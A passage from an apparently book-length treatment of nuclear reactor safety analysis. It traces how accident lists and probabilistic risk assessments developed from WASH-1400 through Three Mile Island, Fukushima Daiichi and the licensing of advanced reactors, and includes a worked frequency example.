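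Leaving a cause out of the tree amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If the analyst had forgotten the shared cause, the answer would have been one in 172,000, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the mistake.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC commissioned the first PRA of nuclear power plants in 1972, partly to reassure the public. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The team examined one pressurised water reactor and one boiling water reactor, and calculated health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

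The commissioners expected the study to confirm the old figure of one meltdown in a million reactor-years, and in 1973 Rasmussen had given them a rough estimate that agreed. The draft of August 1974 put the chance at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, and the final report put it at about one in 20,000. That change is small compared with the uncertainty the team claimed for its accident probabilities, a factor of five either way, and both figures are at least 50 times the one the commissioners expected. At the final report's rate, with 100 reactors running, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country would be about one in 200 each year.

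The team also concluded that most meltdowns would do little harm beyond the plant. The most likely result was less than one death. The worst case it reported, 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

The most useful result was the finding, reported by Wellock, that small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most to the danger. The listed accidents that had dominated licensing contributed much less, probably in part because engineers had spent years designing against them. GE had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could turn into serious accidents.

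### Can such a study be complete?

Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every important accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one big enough to change the overall risk. It had identified every significant source of radioactivity at a plant. A large release required the fuel to melt, and the physical processes that could melt it were well understood. This argument is stronger than a long list of accidents because it works backwards from the harm, so it applies whatever starts the accident. It covers the ways fuel can melt, but it gives much less assurance about how many combinations of faults and mistakes can lead to melting, or how often they will.

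A fire provided an example in March 1975, between the draft and the final report. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged hundreds of safety-related cables, as the NRC's *No Undue Risk* recounts, and disabled systems that designers had treated as separate.

Critics also attacked the study's calculations and its confident executive summary. In July 1977, after letters from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in the mathematical sense. An analyst can at most give reasonable assurance that the omissions are small, and the result is always open to doubt.

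They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that its error bounds were "greatly understated". Hanauer (1979) quotes this passage in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram*. They blamed sparse data, doubtful statistics and the inability to quantify common-cause failures. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television broadcast, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

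The group nevertheless praised the method. The case for using it was that an incomplete study can still rank risks. If small breaks contribute ten times as much risk as large ones, an accident that nobody thought of will raise the total without changing that ratio, so a regulator can sensibly move money and inspectors towards small breaks. This seems right, but the ranking can still mislead if analysts have underestimated shared causes more for one accident than for another, and it is no help with accidents missing from it.

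The NRC accepted the group's findings in January 1979. Its staff dropped their proposed numerical goal for ATWS and relied on engineering judgement instead, though Hanauer still thought risk calculations had helped them understand the problem.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's coolant heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that keeps the coolant's pressure steady. The control rods went in about eight seconds after the pumps stopped, and up to this point it was an ordinary disturbance.

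- **The valve stuck.** It should have closed after about 13 seconds but stayed open, and coolant escaped through it.
- **An indicator misled the operators.** A control room light went out, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. In fact it meant only that the valve's controls had sent the signal to close.
- **Backup feedwater did not arrive.** The pumps started, but workers had left valves in the lines shut. Operators found them after eight minutes. The delay probably did little damage itself, but it took up their attention.
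- **Operators cut back the emergency cooling.** Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. Their training had taught them to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, so within five minutes they throttled the emergency pumps.
- **Circulation stopped.** The main coolant pumps shook as steam passed through them, and operators had switched off the last of them by 100 minutes. The top of the core then boiled dry.

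Operators closed a second valve in the leaking line after about two hours and twenty minutes. About half the core melted. The containment held, and people living nearby received small radiation doses.

The list covered the leak at Three Mile Island but not the operators' response to it. Applicants had to analyse an accidentally opened relief valve, and the design basis covered coolant losses of every size. The emergency pumps could easily have kept up with this leak. But analysts looked for the worst single equipment failure and did not ask what would happen if operators turned down a working safety system. The large break was a sound bounding case for the amount of water a core might need, but it did not show how confusing a small leak could look from the control room, because in a large break the equipment acts before anyone has time to be confused.

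President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, made much the same criticism in October 1979. It found that the industry and its regulators had a "preoccupation" with large breaks, and had assumed that if a plant could handle those, lesser accidents needed little analysis. Large breaks happen so quickly that machines must respond automatically. Smaller accidents are more likely. They unfold slowly, and their outcome depends on what people do.

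An earlier incident had already revealed this kind of accident. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose and the operators shut off the emergency injection, as the operators at Three Mile Island would largely do eighteen months later. After about 20 minutes, the Davis-Besse operators realised that the valve was open and isolated it. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of its power, with fairly new fuel that produced little decay heat, and the core was unharmed. In early 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned his managers that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he asked for new operating instructions. The company had not sent them out by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island.

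The NRC then began to search plant records for near misses of this kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a review, published in 1982, of 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. Reviewers identified 169 events that could have led to severe core damage and judged 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The Three Mile Island accident also restored the reputation of Rasmussen's study. His team had not predicted the sequence of events, but it had pointed to the risks of small leaks and human error. Utilities soon carried out their own risk assessments at plants such as Indian Point and Zion.

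### Rules for particular events

The Three Mile Island accident delayed a decision on failed shutdown because NRC staff wanted to reconsider the changes they had planned for pressurised water reactors. Events at two plants then weakened the industry's case. At Browns Ferry in June 1980, operators pressed the scram buttons and 76 of the 185 rods failed to go in fully. The operators needed four attempts and nearly 15 minutes to insert the rest (Lochbaum, 2015, *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*). Water pressure moves these rods, but water on the other side of each piston has to drain away for them to go in. The rods that stuck were mainly on one side of the core and shared a drain volume, which had probably already partly filled. Two years earlier, manufacturers had told the NRC that if any shared cause could defeat a scram, it would be in the electrical circuits, not in the mechanism that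 moves the rods.

The next failure was electrical. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the breakers that cut power to the rod drives failed to open on 22 February 1983 and again three days later, after poor maintenance that included the wrong lubrication. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. The first time, nobody noticed that the automatic system had failed, and the operators restarted the reactor.

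The NRC adopted its rule on failed shutdown (ATWS) on 26 June 1984. Pressurised water reactors had to add a separate means of stopping the turbine and starting backup feedwater, and those from two of the three manufacturers also needed a second shutdown system. Boiling water reactors needed an automatic way to reduce power by stopping the recirculation pumps, another circuit for inserting the control rods, and a better supply of neutron-absorbing liquid. The new equipment had to be independent of the normal shutdown system, but owners did not have to build all of it to safety-grade standards or add failed shutdown to their design basis accidents. The NRC did not need a complete list of reasons the rods might fail to insert, because most of the equipment would help whatever the reason.

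In 2003, the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* reported no complete scram failure since the rule. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5, which by itself cut the risk by nearly a factor of ten. Estimates of the failure rate still ranged from one in 560,000 demands to one in 18,000. Plants had also run into a problem that nobody had considered when drafting the rule. They had begun leaving fuel in the reactor for longer, which distorted some fuel assemblies so that control rods went in slowly or stopped partway.

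Station blackout followed a similar course. The design basis included a loss of grid power together with the failure of one emergency generator, but losing all the generators went beyond the single-failure criterion. Rasmussen's team had found that a total loss of alternating-current power contributed substantially to the risk at the pressurised water reactor it studied. The NRC adopted its blackout rule in 1988, and most plants settled on a coping time of four or eight hours. Owners could rely on equipment that was not safety-grade, and they did not have to assume a further independent failure. The rule assumed that power could be restored within hours, which proved impossible at Fukushima in 2011.

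## Fukushima Daiichi: a listed hazard set too low

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly every source of power at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. The station blackout lasted from nine days to just over two weeks at four of the six reactors. Three reactor cores melted, and the authorities evacuated about 150,000 people.

Unlike failed shutdown, which was missing from the AEC's list, tsunamis were on the list at Fukushima, but the assumed wave was too small. A mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in 2011 that the plant's owner had considered tsunamis both in choosing the site and in designing the plant.

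### Three metres, six metres, fifteen metres

The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) traces the original figure to the 1960s. The designers had no historical records of tsunami heights at the site and no evidence of earthquakes directly offshore, so they used the 1960 Chilean tsunami, which reached 3.1 metres at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also cut away much of the natural cliff, which was about 35 metres high, before building. According to the American Nuclear Society, this made it easier to bring in equipment by sea.

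In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis. The method relied on historical earthquakes and assumed that no earthquake would generate a tsunami along the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, so it could not predict a large wave from there. Using this method, TEPCO raised the assumed tsunami height to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres. It reached the higher figure in 2009 and responded by raising the motors of some cooling pumps.

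Also in 2002, a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO modelled a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima to test this idea. The modelled wave reached around 15 metres and flooded the main buildings. TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review which earthquake models were appropriate, and that review was still under way in March 2011. TEPCO took no interim precautions, and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not demand any.

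| Level | Approximate height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami in the original design | 3.1 m |
| Ground at the seafront pumps | 4 m |
| First wave on 11 March 2011 | 4–5 m |
| Tsunami that the seawalls were built to stop | 5.5 m |
| TEPCO's estimate of 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Ground at reactors 1 to 4 | 10 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation of 2008 | 15 m |
| Second wave on 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

Flood damage can jump sharply when the water rises past a certain height. A nine-metre wave would have wrecked the seafront pumps but left the main buildings dry, while one a few metres higher could pour into rooms full of electrical equipment. Engineers call such a jump a cliff-edge effect. At Fukushima the important threshold was the ground level, which anyone could read off a drawing. It was harder to decide how high the sea could rise, because the plant's design limits the size of a pipe break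 but not the height of a wave.

The shaking also exceeded the original design, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had seriously damaged safety equipment. Japanese engineers had built in generous margins against earthquakes, which allow a part such as a pipe support to carry somewhat more than its rated load. A basement that is not watertight has no similar margin against flooding, because it starts to fill as soon as water reaches the door.

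### How one earthquake disabled the layers

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. The other three were already shut down for maintenance. The plant had several power lines, but they came from only two source stations, and the earthquake disabled both. The diesel generators started as intended. For about the next 50 minutes, the plant withstood the loss of grid power, an accident it had been designed for.

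The seawalls held back the first wave. The second, about ten minutes later, destroyed the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling. Ten of the plant's 13 diesel generators were water-cooled and could not run for long without those pumps. The other three were air-cooled and did not need them. Two of these survived the flood but could not deliver power, because their switchgear, the equipment that directs power around the plant, was in a basement that flooded. Only the air-cooled generator at Unit 6, on higher ground, kept supplying power. The designers had varied the cooling but had not separated the equipment the generators relied on, so the flood still caused a common-cause failure.

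Water also reached the batteries or their connections at Units 1, 2 and 4, which lost direct current within about 15 minutes. The designers had expected the batteries to last through an eight-hour blackout. Operators had no procedure for losing both alternating and direct current, and the instruments in the control room for Units 1 and 2 stopped working.

Several of the cooling systems needed no alternating current, so this second loss mattered a great deal. At Unit 1, steam could rise into tubes in a tank of cold water, condense, and run back to the reactor by gravity. The tank held enough water for eight hours. Just before the wave arrived, operators had closed a valve in this circuit, following a procedure meant to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. They then lost the power to open it and the indicator showing its position, and the core had no cooling from then on. Other valves in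 the circuit, inside the containment, were designed to close when their control power failed, and apparently did.

Unit 2 was luckier because its operators had started a pump driven by the reactor's steam, which kept running without any control for almost three days. Its designers had promised only four hours of operation. Staff needed 11 hours to find out that it was working. Unit 3 still had battery power, and a similar pump there ran for about 20 hours before a second steam-driven system took over. Operators later shut that system down before they had another source of water ready, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours.

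The government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* (2012) criticised this decision and compared it with the response at Fukushima Daini, a TEPCO plant 12 kilometres to the south. Staff there generally checked that the next source of water worked before giving up the last one, and all four reactors reached a safe, cold state. The comparison is a little unfair, as the committee partly acknowledged, because Daini had kept its outside power and, as TEPCO's 2012 investigation pointed out, faced a smaller tsunami.

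### Disagreements about the cause

TEPCO blamed the hazard estimate. Neither the company nor the government's earthquake researchers had expected several sections of the fault to break together, over an area about 500 kilometres long and 200 wide. The IAEA agrees that Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, but adds that earthquakes above magnitude 9 had struck similar parts of the Pacific rim, in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964.

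This defence is weaker than it looks, because TEPCO's own trial calculation had produced a 15-metre wave from a much smaller earthquake. The close match with the real height was partly luck, since a different kind of earthquake caused the real wave, and in 2008 the experts had not agreed on which model to use. But an estimate that put the water five metres above ground level, even a disputed one, was surely a good reason for TEPCO to make some rooms watertight or move some switchgear uphill while the experts argued.

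NAIIC, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, reported in 2012 that the accident was "manmade". It found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. It also accused TEPCO of using probabilities selectively, citing a low calculated chance of a large tsunami as grounds for doing nothing while arguing elsewhere that such calculations were too uncertain to guide safety decisions. In the commission's view, TEPCO was worried about interruptions to its plants' operation and weakening its position in lawsuits.

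The commission criticized the regulator just as harshly. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it let companies decide whether to adopt measures against severe accidents. It told them they did not need to consider a station blackout, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The Investigation Committee was milder, calling the preparations of both TEPCO and NISA insufficient. The IAEA noted that Japanese law did not require owners to reassess natural hazards.

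NAIIC also disagreed with TEPCO by arguing that the earthquake might have opened a small leak in Unit 1. Radiation kept investigators from checking the pipes. Three years later, the IAEA found no indication of such damage, so the flood remains a much better explanation.

The accident also led to criticism of the design basis method. Nourbakhsh explains in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that American regulators had made few direct rules about severe accidents because they trusted defence in depth to make them very improbable. The task force that the NRC set up in 2011 to study the accident wanted explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis, within a framework that was "logical, systematic, and coherent". In *Nuclear Regulation in the United States and a Possible Framework*, Bevelacqua (2013) went further and argued that three major accidents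 in about 35 years showed that conventional regulation needed to change.

The American Nuclear Society disagreed, at least about the United States. It said that American plants were designed for the worst natural events of the past 10,000 years, so a flood that far above the design basis should not happen there. But in 2012 the NRC told owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods, and most sites found at least one kind of flooding worse than the plant had been designed for. Many of the excesses were small or easy to deal with, but American plants clearly also had old design values that were too low.

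These explanations are mostly compatible. A stronger regulator could have made TEPCO act on the 15-metre figure, and the method would then have worked at Fukushima. But estimates of rare floods rely on short records and contested science, so some will be too low even with a good regulator. A plant therefore needs some protection that does not depend on the estimate.

### Equipment for an unspecified cause

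After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for fires or explosions that destroyed a large area of the site. NAIIC thought the same measures might have prevented the accident if Japan had adopted them. Although the measures were not designed for tsunamis, a spare pump can cool a reactor whatever disabled the first one.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to extend this idea to natural disasters, and in 2019 it made the order a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155. Planners start by assuming that the plant has lost all its alternating-current power and its normal access to the sea, river or other body of water that takes away its heat, and that this happens to every reactor on the site at once. They must then show how staff would keep the cores and spent fuel cool and the containments intact for as long as necessary, whereas the older station blackout rule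 assumed a fixed number of hours.

The industry's plan has three stages. Operators first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then use portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables stored at the plant. Finally, more equipment arrives from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix.

NRC staff drafted a rule that would have made owners take account of the recalculated floods and earthquakes when protecting the stored equipment. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement, so the final rule requires only reasonable protection against hazards of the size assumed in the original design basis. The majority preferred to handle the new figures plant by plant and to impose only changes that passed the agency's usual tests. Under those tests, Nourbakhsh explains, the NRC ignores cost when a measure is necessary for "adequate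 protection" of the public but may weigh cost against benefit for anything beyond that.

The two dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that the NRC had spent years reassessing the hazards and was now letting plants prepare for the old ones. Many owners had already checked their plans against the new figures, so the vote probably had less practical effect than this objection suggests. But the dissenters seem right in principle, because if owners store backup equipment at a height based on the old flood estimate, an error in that estimate can disable the installed and portable equipment together, as it did with the generators and switchgear at Fukushima.

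### What portable pumps can and cannot do

TEPCO improvised much of this in 2011 and ran into difficulties, but the amount of water needed was not one of them. At full power, Unit 1 produced about 1,400 MW of heat to generate 460 MW of electricity. When fire engines began injecting water, about 13 hours after shutdown, decay heat had fallen to roughly 8 MW by the Way–Wigner formula, enough to boil away about 3.4 kilograms of water a second. An ordinary fire engine can pump many times that.

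Getting the water into the reactor was much harder. Pressure in Unit 1 was still about 70 atmospheres that evening, and the fire engines could inject water only below about eight. Lowering the pressure deliberately meant opening relief valves, which needed electricity. The pressure eventually fell by an unknown path, but by then fuel had probably been melting for hours. For the first five and a half hours, workers supplied the reactor with a single truck that carried one tonne of water, enough for about five minutes at the rate above, and had to keep going back to refill.

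Power trucks had similar trouble. The first reached the site about six hours after the blackout began, and there were 23 by the next morning. Workers still had to find an undamaged transformer and lay cables through debris, while aftershocks and further tsunami alerts interrupted the work. They had restored a low-voltage supply for Unit 1 and were ready to pump in seawater, but within minutes a hydrogen explosion in the reactor building damaged both the power supply and the seawater injection equipment. Two days later, an explosion at Unit 3 damaged hoses and fire engines and disabled the route for venting Unit 2.

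Unit 2 is the clearest example of a missed opportunity. According to the Investigation Committee, fire hoses were ready by about 5 a.m. on 14 March, while the steam-driven pump was still running. The committee thought staff should have lowered the reactor pressure and switched to the hoses then, but they waited. The pump failed around midday, and seawater did not enter the reactor until shortly before 8 p.m.

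General-purpose equipment can therefore replace a lost function even if nobody foresaw why it would be lost, as long as the plant has suitable connections, a way to reduce pressure without normal power, a few working instruments and trained people who can reach the site. The equipment also takes time to set up, so portable pumps would not help in the first minutes of a large pipe break or a failed shutdown, and they cannot repair a containment that has already failed. The approach works because a reactor needs only a few known things to stay safe after shutdown.

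### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

The IAEA has dealt with the same problem by changing what designers of new plants must consider. Its design requirements, published in 2012 and revised in 2016 after the accident, use two ideas that European regulators and designers had developed earlier.

Design extension conditions are accidents outside the traditional design basis that the designer must still plan for, keeping any release of radioactivity within acceptable limits. Some, such as a station blackout, involve several failures but no serious damage to the fuel. In others, the core melts. Analysts may use realistic assumptions, as they may for other events beyond the design basis. Unlike the AEC in the 1960s, the IAEA requires the designer to provide for a meltdown even if the emergency cooling is very reliable.

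Some accidents would still be too violent or too fast for any containment to handle. For these, the IAEA requires "practical elimination", which means the designer must show that conditions leading to an early or large release are either physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", extremely unlikely. An early release comes too soon for evacuation and similar measures to be fully effective, and a large release would need protective measures too extensive or long-lasting to be acceptable.

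This is almost the definition of a bounded failure envelope. The designer has to identify each way such a release could happen, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel, a large hydrogen explosion, or a pipe that lets radioactivity bypass the containment. For each one, the designer has to point to specific features that prevent it and support the claim with experiments, engineering analysis and probabilities. A low calculated probability is not enough by itself, since GE's estimate for failed shutdown would easily have passed a test based on probability alone.

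Proof that an event is physically impossible is the stronger kind because it does not depend on failure rates, but it holds only where its assumptions hold. TEPCO had filled the containments at Fukushima with nitrogen so hydrogen could not burn inside them, and the IAEA found that this worked. The hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings, which contained ordinary air, and exploded there. One of the buildings destroyed was at Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel. TEPCO believes the hydrogen in that building came from Unit 3 when workers vented Unit 3.

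## Advanced reactors: building the list from a blank sheet

Several companies want to build reactors cooled by molten salt or helium instead of water. Their designers know a good deal about the physics, but few such plants have ever run, and many of the accidents in Chapter 15 could not happen in them. These reactors are the closest thing in nuclear power to a new technology.

A large pipe break in a water-cooled reactor is dangerous mainly because the coolant flashes to steam. Helium coolant cannot flash because it is already a gas. Most molten-salt designs run near atmospheric pressure, and the salts boil at well over 1,000 °C, so a broken pipe would spill coolant without a violent blowdown. Some designers dissolve the uranium in the salt, so there is no cladding to keep below 2,200 °F and no solid fuel to melt.

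Other hazards replace these. Salt can freeze and block a pipe. Air that enters a hot gas-cooled reactor can oxidise the graphite in its core. At Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, water repeatedly leaked into the reactor from the bearings of the helium circulators. In June 1984, after moisture had entered the reactor, six of the 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop in during a scram.

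American regulators reviewed the accidents case by case for Fort St. Vrain and for Peach Bottom Unit 1, another early gas-cooled plant. According to the NRC, they never wrote a standard review plan for such reactors because there seemed to be little demand for one and the designs varied widely. In March 2026 the agency issued Regulatory Guide 1.254, which describes how to build an accident list for any type of reactor. Applicants may use a different method if they can justify it.

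### Why start without a list?

Much of the pressure to start from a blank sheet came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert group that advises the NRC and descends from Teller's committee. In letters from 2019 to 2021, which the NRC guide reproduces in part, the ACRS warned of a "tendency to believe in the perfection of new designs". A designer who has eliminated the main accidents of an older reactor can easily assume that few accidents remain possible.

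NRC staff add that analysts who begin with an old list may carry over its assumptions without noticing. Such analysts also tend to focus on which entries apply when they should be asking what is missing.

Existing lists still contain a lot of experience worth keeping, so the staff have analysts do their own search first and then compare the results with those lists.

### The search for initiating events

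The work starts with a team of at least three people. Between them they should understand the reactor's physics, its equipment, how operators will run it and whatever is unusual about the technology.

The team first looks for every significant source of radioactivity in every operating state, including refuelling and shutdown. In a molten-salt plant, these sources include any equipment that cleans the salt while the reactor runs. The team also looks for chemicals that could start an accident or make a release worse, and identifies the barriers between each source and the outside world.

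The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment in Tennessee is a good argument for searching this widely, because an analyst who considered only the running reactor would have missed a hazard that developed after it closed. Operators shut it down in 1969 and let the fuel salt solidify in its tanks. Radiation then slowly freed fluorine from the salt, and some of the uranium turned into a gas. In 1994 workers discovered that more than two kilograms of uranium had moved through the pipes to a charcoal filter, raising some concern that it could start a chain reaction there.

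Next, the team works out which safety functions keep the radioactivity in place, such as controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and preventing harmful chemical reactions. For each function, it identifies the equipment and operator actions needed and the minimum performance that counts as success. It also defines how a sequence can end, either with the plant in a safe, stable state or with radioactive material escaping.

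Only then does the team search for initiating events. Inductive methods start with a fault and ask what would happen. Deductive methods start with an unwanted result and ask how it could come about. The NRC guide describes these common methods and, for most of them, their weaknesses:

| Method | What the analyst does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis (inductive) | Assumes that each part fails in each possible way and traces the effects | Common-cause failures, human errors, software faults and harmful interactions between working parts |
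| Hazard and operability study (inductive) | Applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure | Interactions between parts of the system |
| Preliminary hazard analysis (inductive) | Meets other experts early in the design to identify dangerous materials and conditions | Hazards that nobody in the room foresees, and interactions between hazards |
| Fault tree analysis (deductive) | Starts with one failure and traces its causes | Harm that occurs when nothing has failed, and the effects of timing |
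| Master logic diagram (deductive) | Starts with a release and divides it into ever more specific causes | Much the same things as a fault tree |

For example, a team might apply the word "less" to the temperature of a salt pipe. If the salt gets cold enough to freeze, it stops flowing and no longer carries heat away from the reactor, which gets hotter. Another team could start with a release of radioactivity from the salt-cleaning equipment and work back through a leak, a corroded weld and an error in the salt's chemistry.

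Failure modes and effects analysis needs an adjustment for reactors. A plant that meets the single-failure criterion should survive the loss of any one component, so studying components one at a time may reveal no accidents. Analysts therefore also assume the failure of whole systems, or of one complete set of redundant equipment.

NRC staff recommend combining inductive and deductive methods, especially for designs with little or no operating experience. This is sensible, but several of the methods are weak at finding interactions between parts, so two methods can produce the same list and both may have missed the same thing. At Three Mile Island, a search for broken parts would have found the stuck valve, but not the misleading indicator light or the operators' decision to cut back the emergency cooling. The guide therefore also calls for a search for accidents caused by human mistakes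 in operation, maintenance or testing.

### Grouping and checking

Analysts then group the initiating events, much as they do for water-cooled plants. They may leave out an event only for a technical reason that accounts for uncertainty in the design and its operation.

For each group, analysts use event trees or similar diagrams to work out what could happen next. These sequences include operator actions, events that affect several reactors on one site, and hazards that arrive together, such as an earthquake followed by a tsunami. Under the NRC guide, analysts must put every sequence into one of the categories that the licensing rules use, and they may not drop any at this stage.

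The analysts then choose the bounding cases. A bounding case need not be an accident that could really happen. The analysts can combine several initiating events, or exaggerate the consequences of one, as long as the result is at least as demanding for the safety equipment as everything else in the group.

The guide includes several checks for completeness:

- The list must include every relevant initiating event that has already occurred at similar plants.
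- Analysts look at earlier studies of other designs for ideas they have missed.
- People outside the team review the search, the sequences and the final list.
- Analysts compare the final list with those for similar plants and justify any differences.
- They repeat the search as the design develops, and revisit the list throughout the plant's life.

Each check can reveal an omission, but none can prove that the list is complete. NRC staff aim for a "reasonably complete" set of initiating events. Comparison with experience is probably the strongest check, but it is least effective for new designs, where it is most needed.

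A better reason for confidence is similar to the one Rasmussen's team gave. Analysts may miss a cause, but they know where the radioactive material is and which barriers must fail for it to escape, whatever the cause.

### What reviewers made of an earlier list

In the 1980s, NRC staff had to judge a list of design basis accidents for an unfamiliar reactor. The Department of Energy wanted to develop the modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, a plant with four small helium-cooled reactors. In 1986 the department submitted a preliminary safety document for review before any formal licence application.

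The designers used a PRA to choose their accidents. Several began with water leaking from a steam generator into the helium, an event with no real counterpart in a water-cooled plant. The designers expected tiny ceramic-coated fuel particles to hold in nearly all the fission products, so they did not include a conventional containment.

The staff published a draft evaluation in 1989. They would not rely on the PRA's systematic search alone for a design with so little operating experience, so they added more severe events based on engineering judgement. These included a withdrawal of the control rods in which the reactor failed to scram, and long losses of cooling. The staff also questioned the lack of a conventional containment. The plant was never built, so nobody found out whether the department's list was missing anything.

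### Sorting sequences by frequency

The designers' approach survived in a voluntary method from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association. NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019) describes the method as a process for selecting events and classifying equipment. NEI issued the current version, NEI 18-04, in August 2019, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020 for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant.

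The method starts with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts group similar event sequences, then sort the groups by how often each is expected to occur at the whole plant. They compare each group's radiation dose at the plant's boundary with a target that depends on its frequency.

| Category | Frequency per plant-year | Dose target |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Above 10⁻² (once in 100 years) | At most 1 rem |
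| Design basis event | 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ | Rises from 1 to 25 rem as frequency falls |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ (once in two million years) | Rises from 25 to 750 rem as frequency falls |

The target is much like Farmer's curve of 1967, with dose in place of the amount of iodine released. A dose of 750 rem would probably kill someone without intensive treatment, so the target allows it only at the lowest frequencies. The target is for judging a design's margins, and a result just inside the line does not by itself make the design acceptable. Sequences below the cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁷ stay in the PRA, where analysts can check whether a slightly rarer accident would be far worse.

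In this method, a design basis event is a sequence from the PRA, in which any equipment may help. To turn it into a design basis accident, the analyst assumes that only safety-related equipment responds and repeats the calculation with pessimistic assumptions. The dose must stay within 25 rem. Safety-related equipment meets the strictest quality standards, so designers have to decide which equipment to classify as safety-related. Some of the other equipment gets "special treatment" because it still matters to safety.

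#### A worked example

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling three times in 100 years. Each time, a backup system should start, but it fails once in 100 demands. If the backup fails, a reserve system should take over. The reserve fails once in 1,000 demands if its failures are independent of the backup's. If both can fail from a shared cause, such as the loss of a common power supply, suppose the reserve fails in one of every ten cases where the backup has failed.

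The frequency of losing both systems is:

- Independent: 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year
- Shared cause: 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year

| Sequence | Independent systems | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Backup works | 3 × 10⁻²: anticipated occurrence | 3 × 10⁻²: anticipated occurrence |
| Backup fails, reserve works | 3 × 10⁻⁴: design basis event | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴: design basis event |
| Both fail | 3 × 10⁻⁷: below the cut-off | 3 × 10⁻⁵: beyond-design-basis event |

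If the systems fail independently, the double failure is too rare to fall in any of the three categories. The shared cause makes it 100 times as frequent, which puts it in one of them, with a dose target of roughly 55 rem.

A much weaker link would also bring the double failure up to the cut-off. The reserve would only have to fail about once in every 600 cases where the backup has failed. Independent failures already account for one in 1,000, so the shared cause needs to add only about one in 1,500. It would be very hard to show that a new design has no link of that size. The result also depends on whether frequency is counted per reactor or per plant. If a plant had four such reactors, even the independent double failure would occur at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per plant-year, which is above the cut-off.

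The design basis accident comes from the middle row, where the backup has failed and the reserve works. The designers have to either make the reserve safety-related or show that other safety-related features can protect the reactor without it, and they can't count an ordinary pump among those features even if it would probably help.

### What Part 53 requires

Applicants can also use Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026 and covers reactors of any type. According to the NRC, applicants under Part 53 must identify events ranging from anticipated occurrences to "very unlikely event sequences". Together, these events must cover suitable combinations of equipment failures, human errors, and hazards inside and outside the plant.

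Applicants must support the list with a PRA, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. The older rules in Part 50 do not require a risk evaluation, though an applicant who chooses NEI 18-04 needs one in practice.

Part 53 keeps the design basis accident and requires the applicant to analyse at least one, against safety criteria separate from those for other events. The analysis must confirm that the plant's design and operating programmes are adequate, and establish what its equipment and staff must be able to do. The list of accidents therefore still determines much of the design, as it does for a water-cooled reactor.

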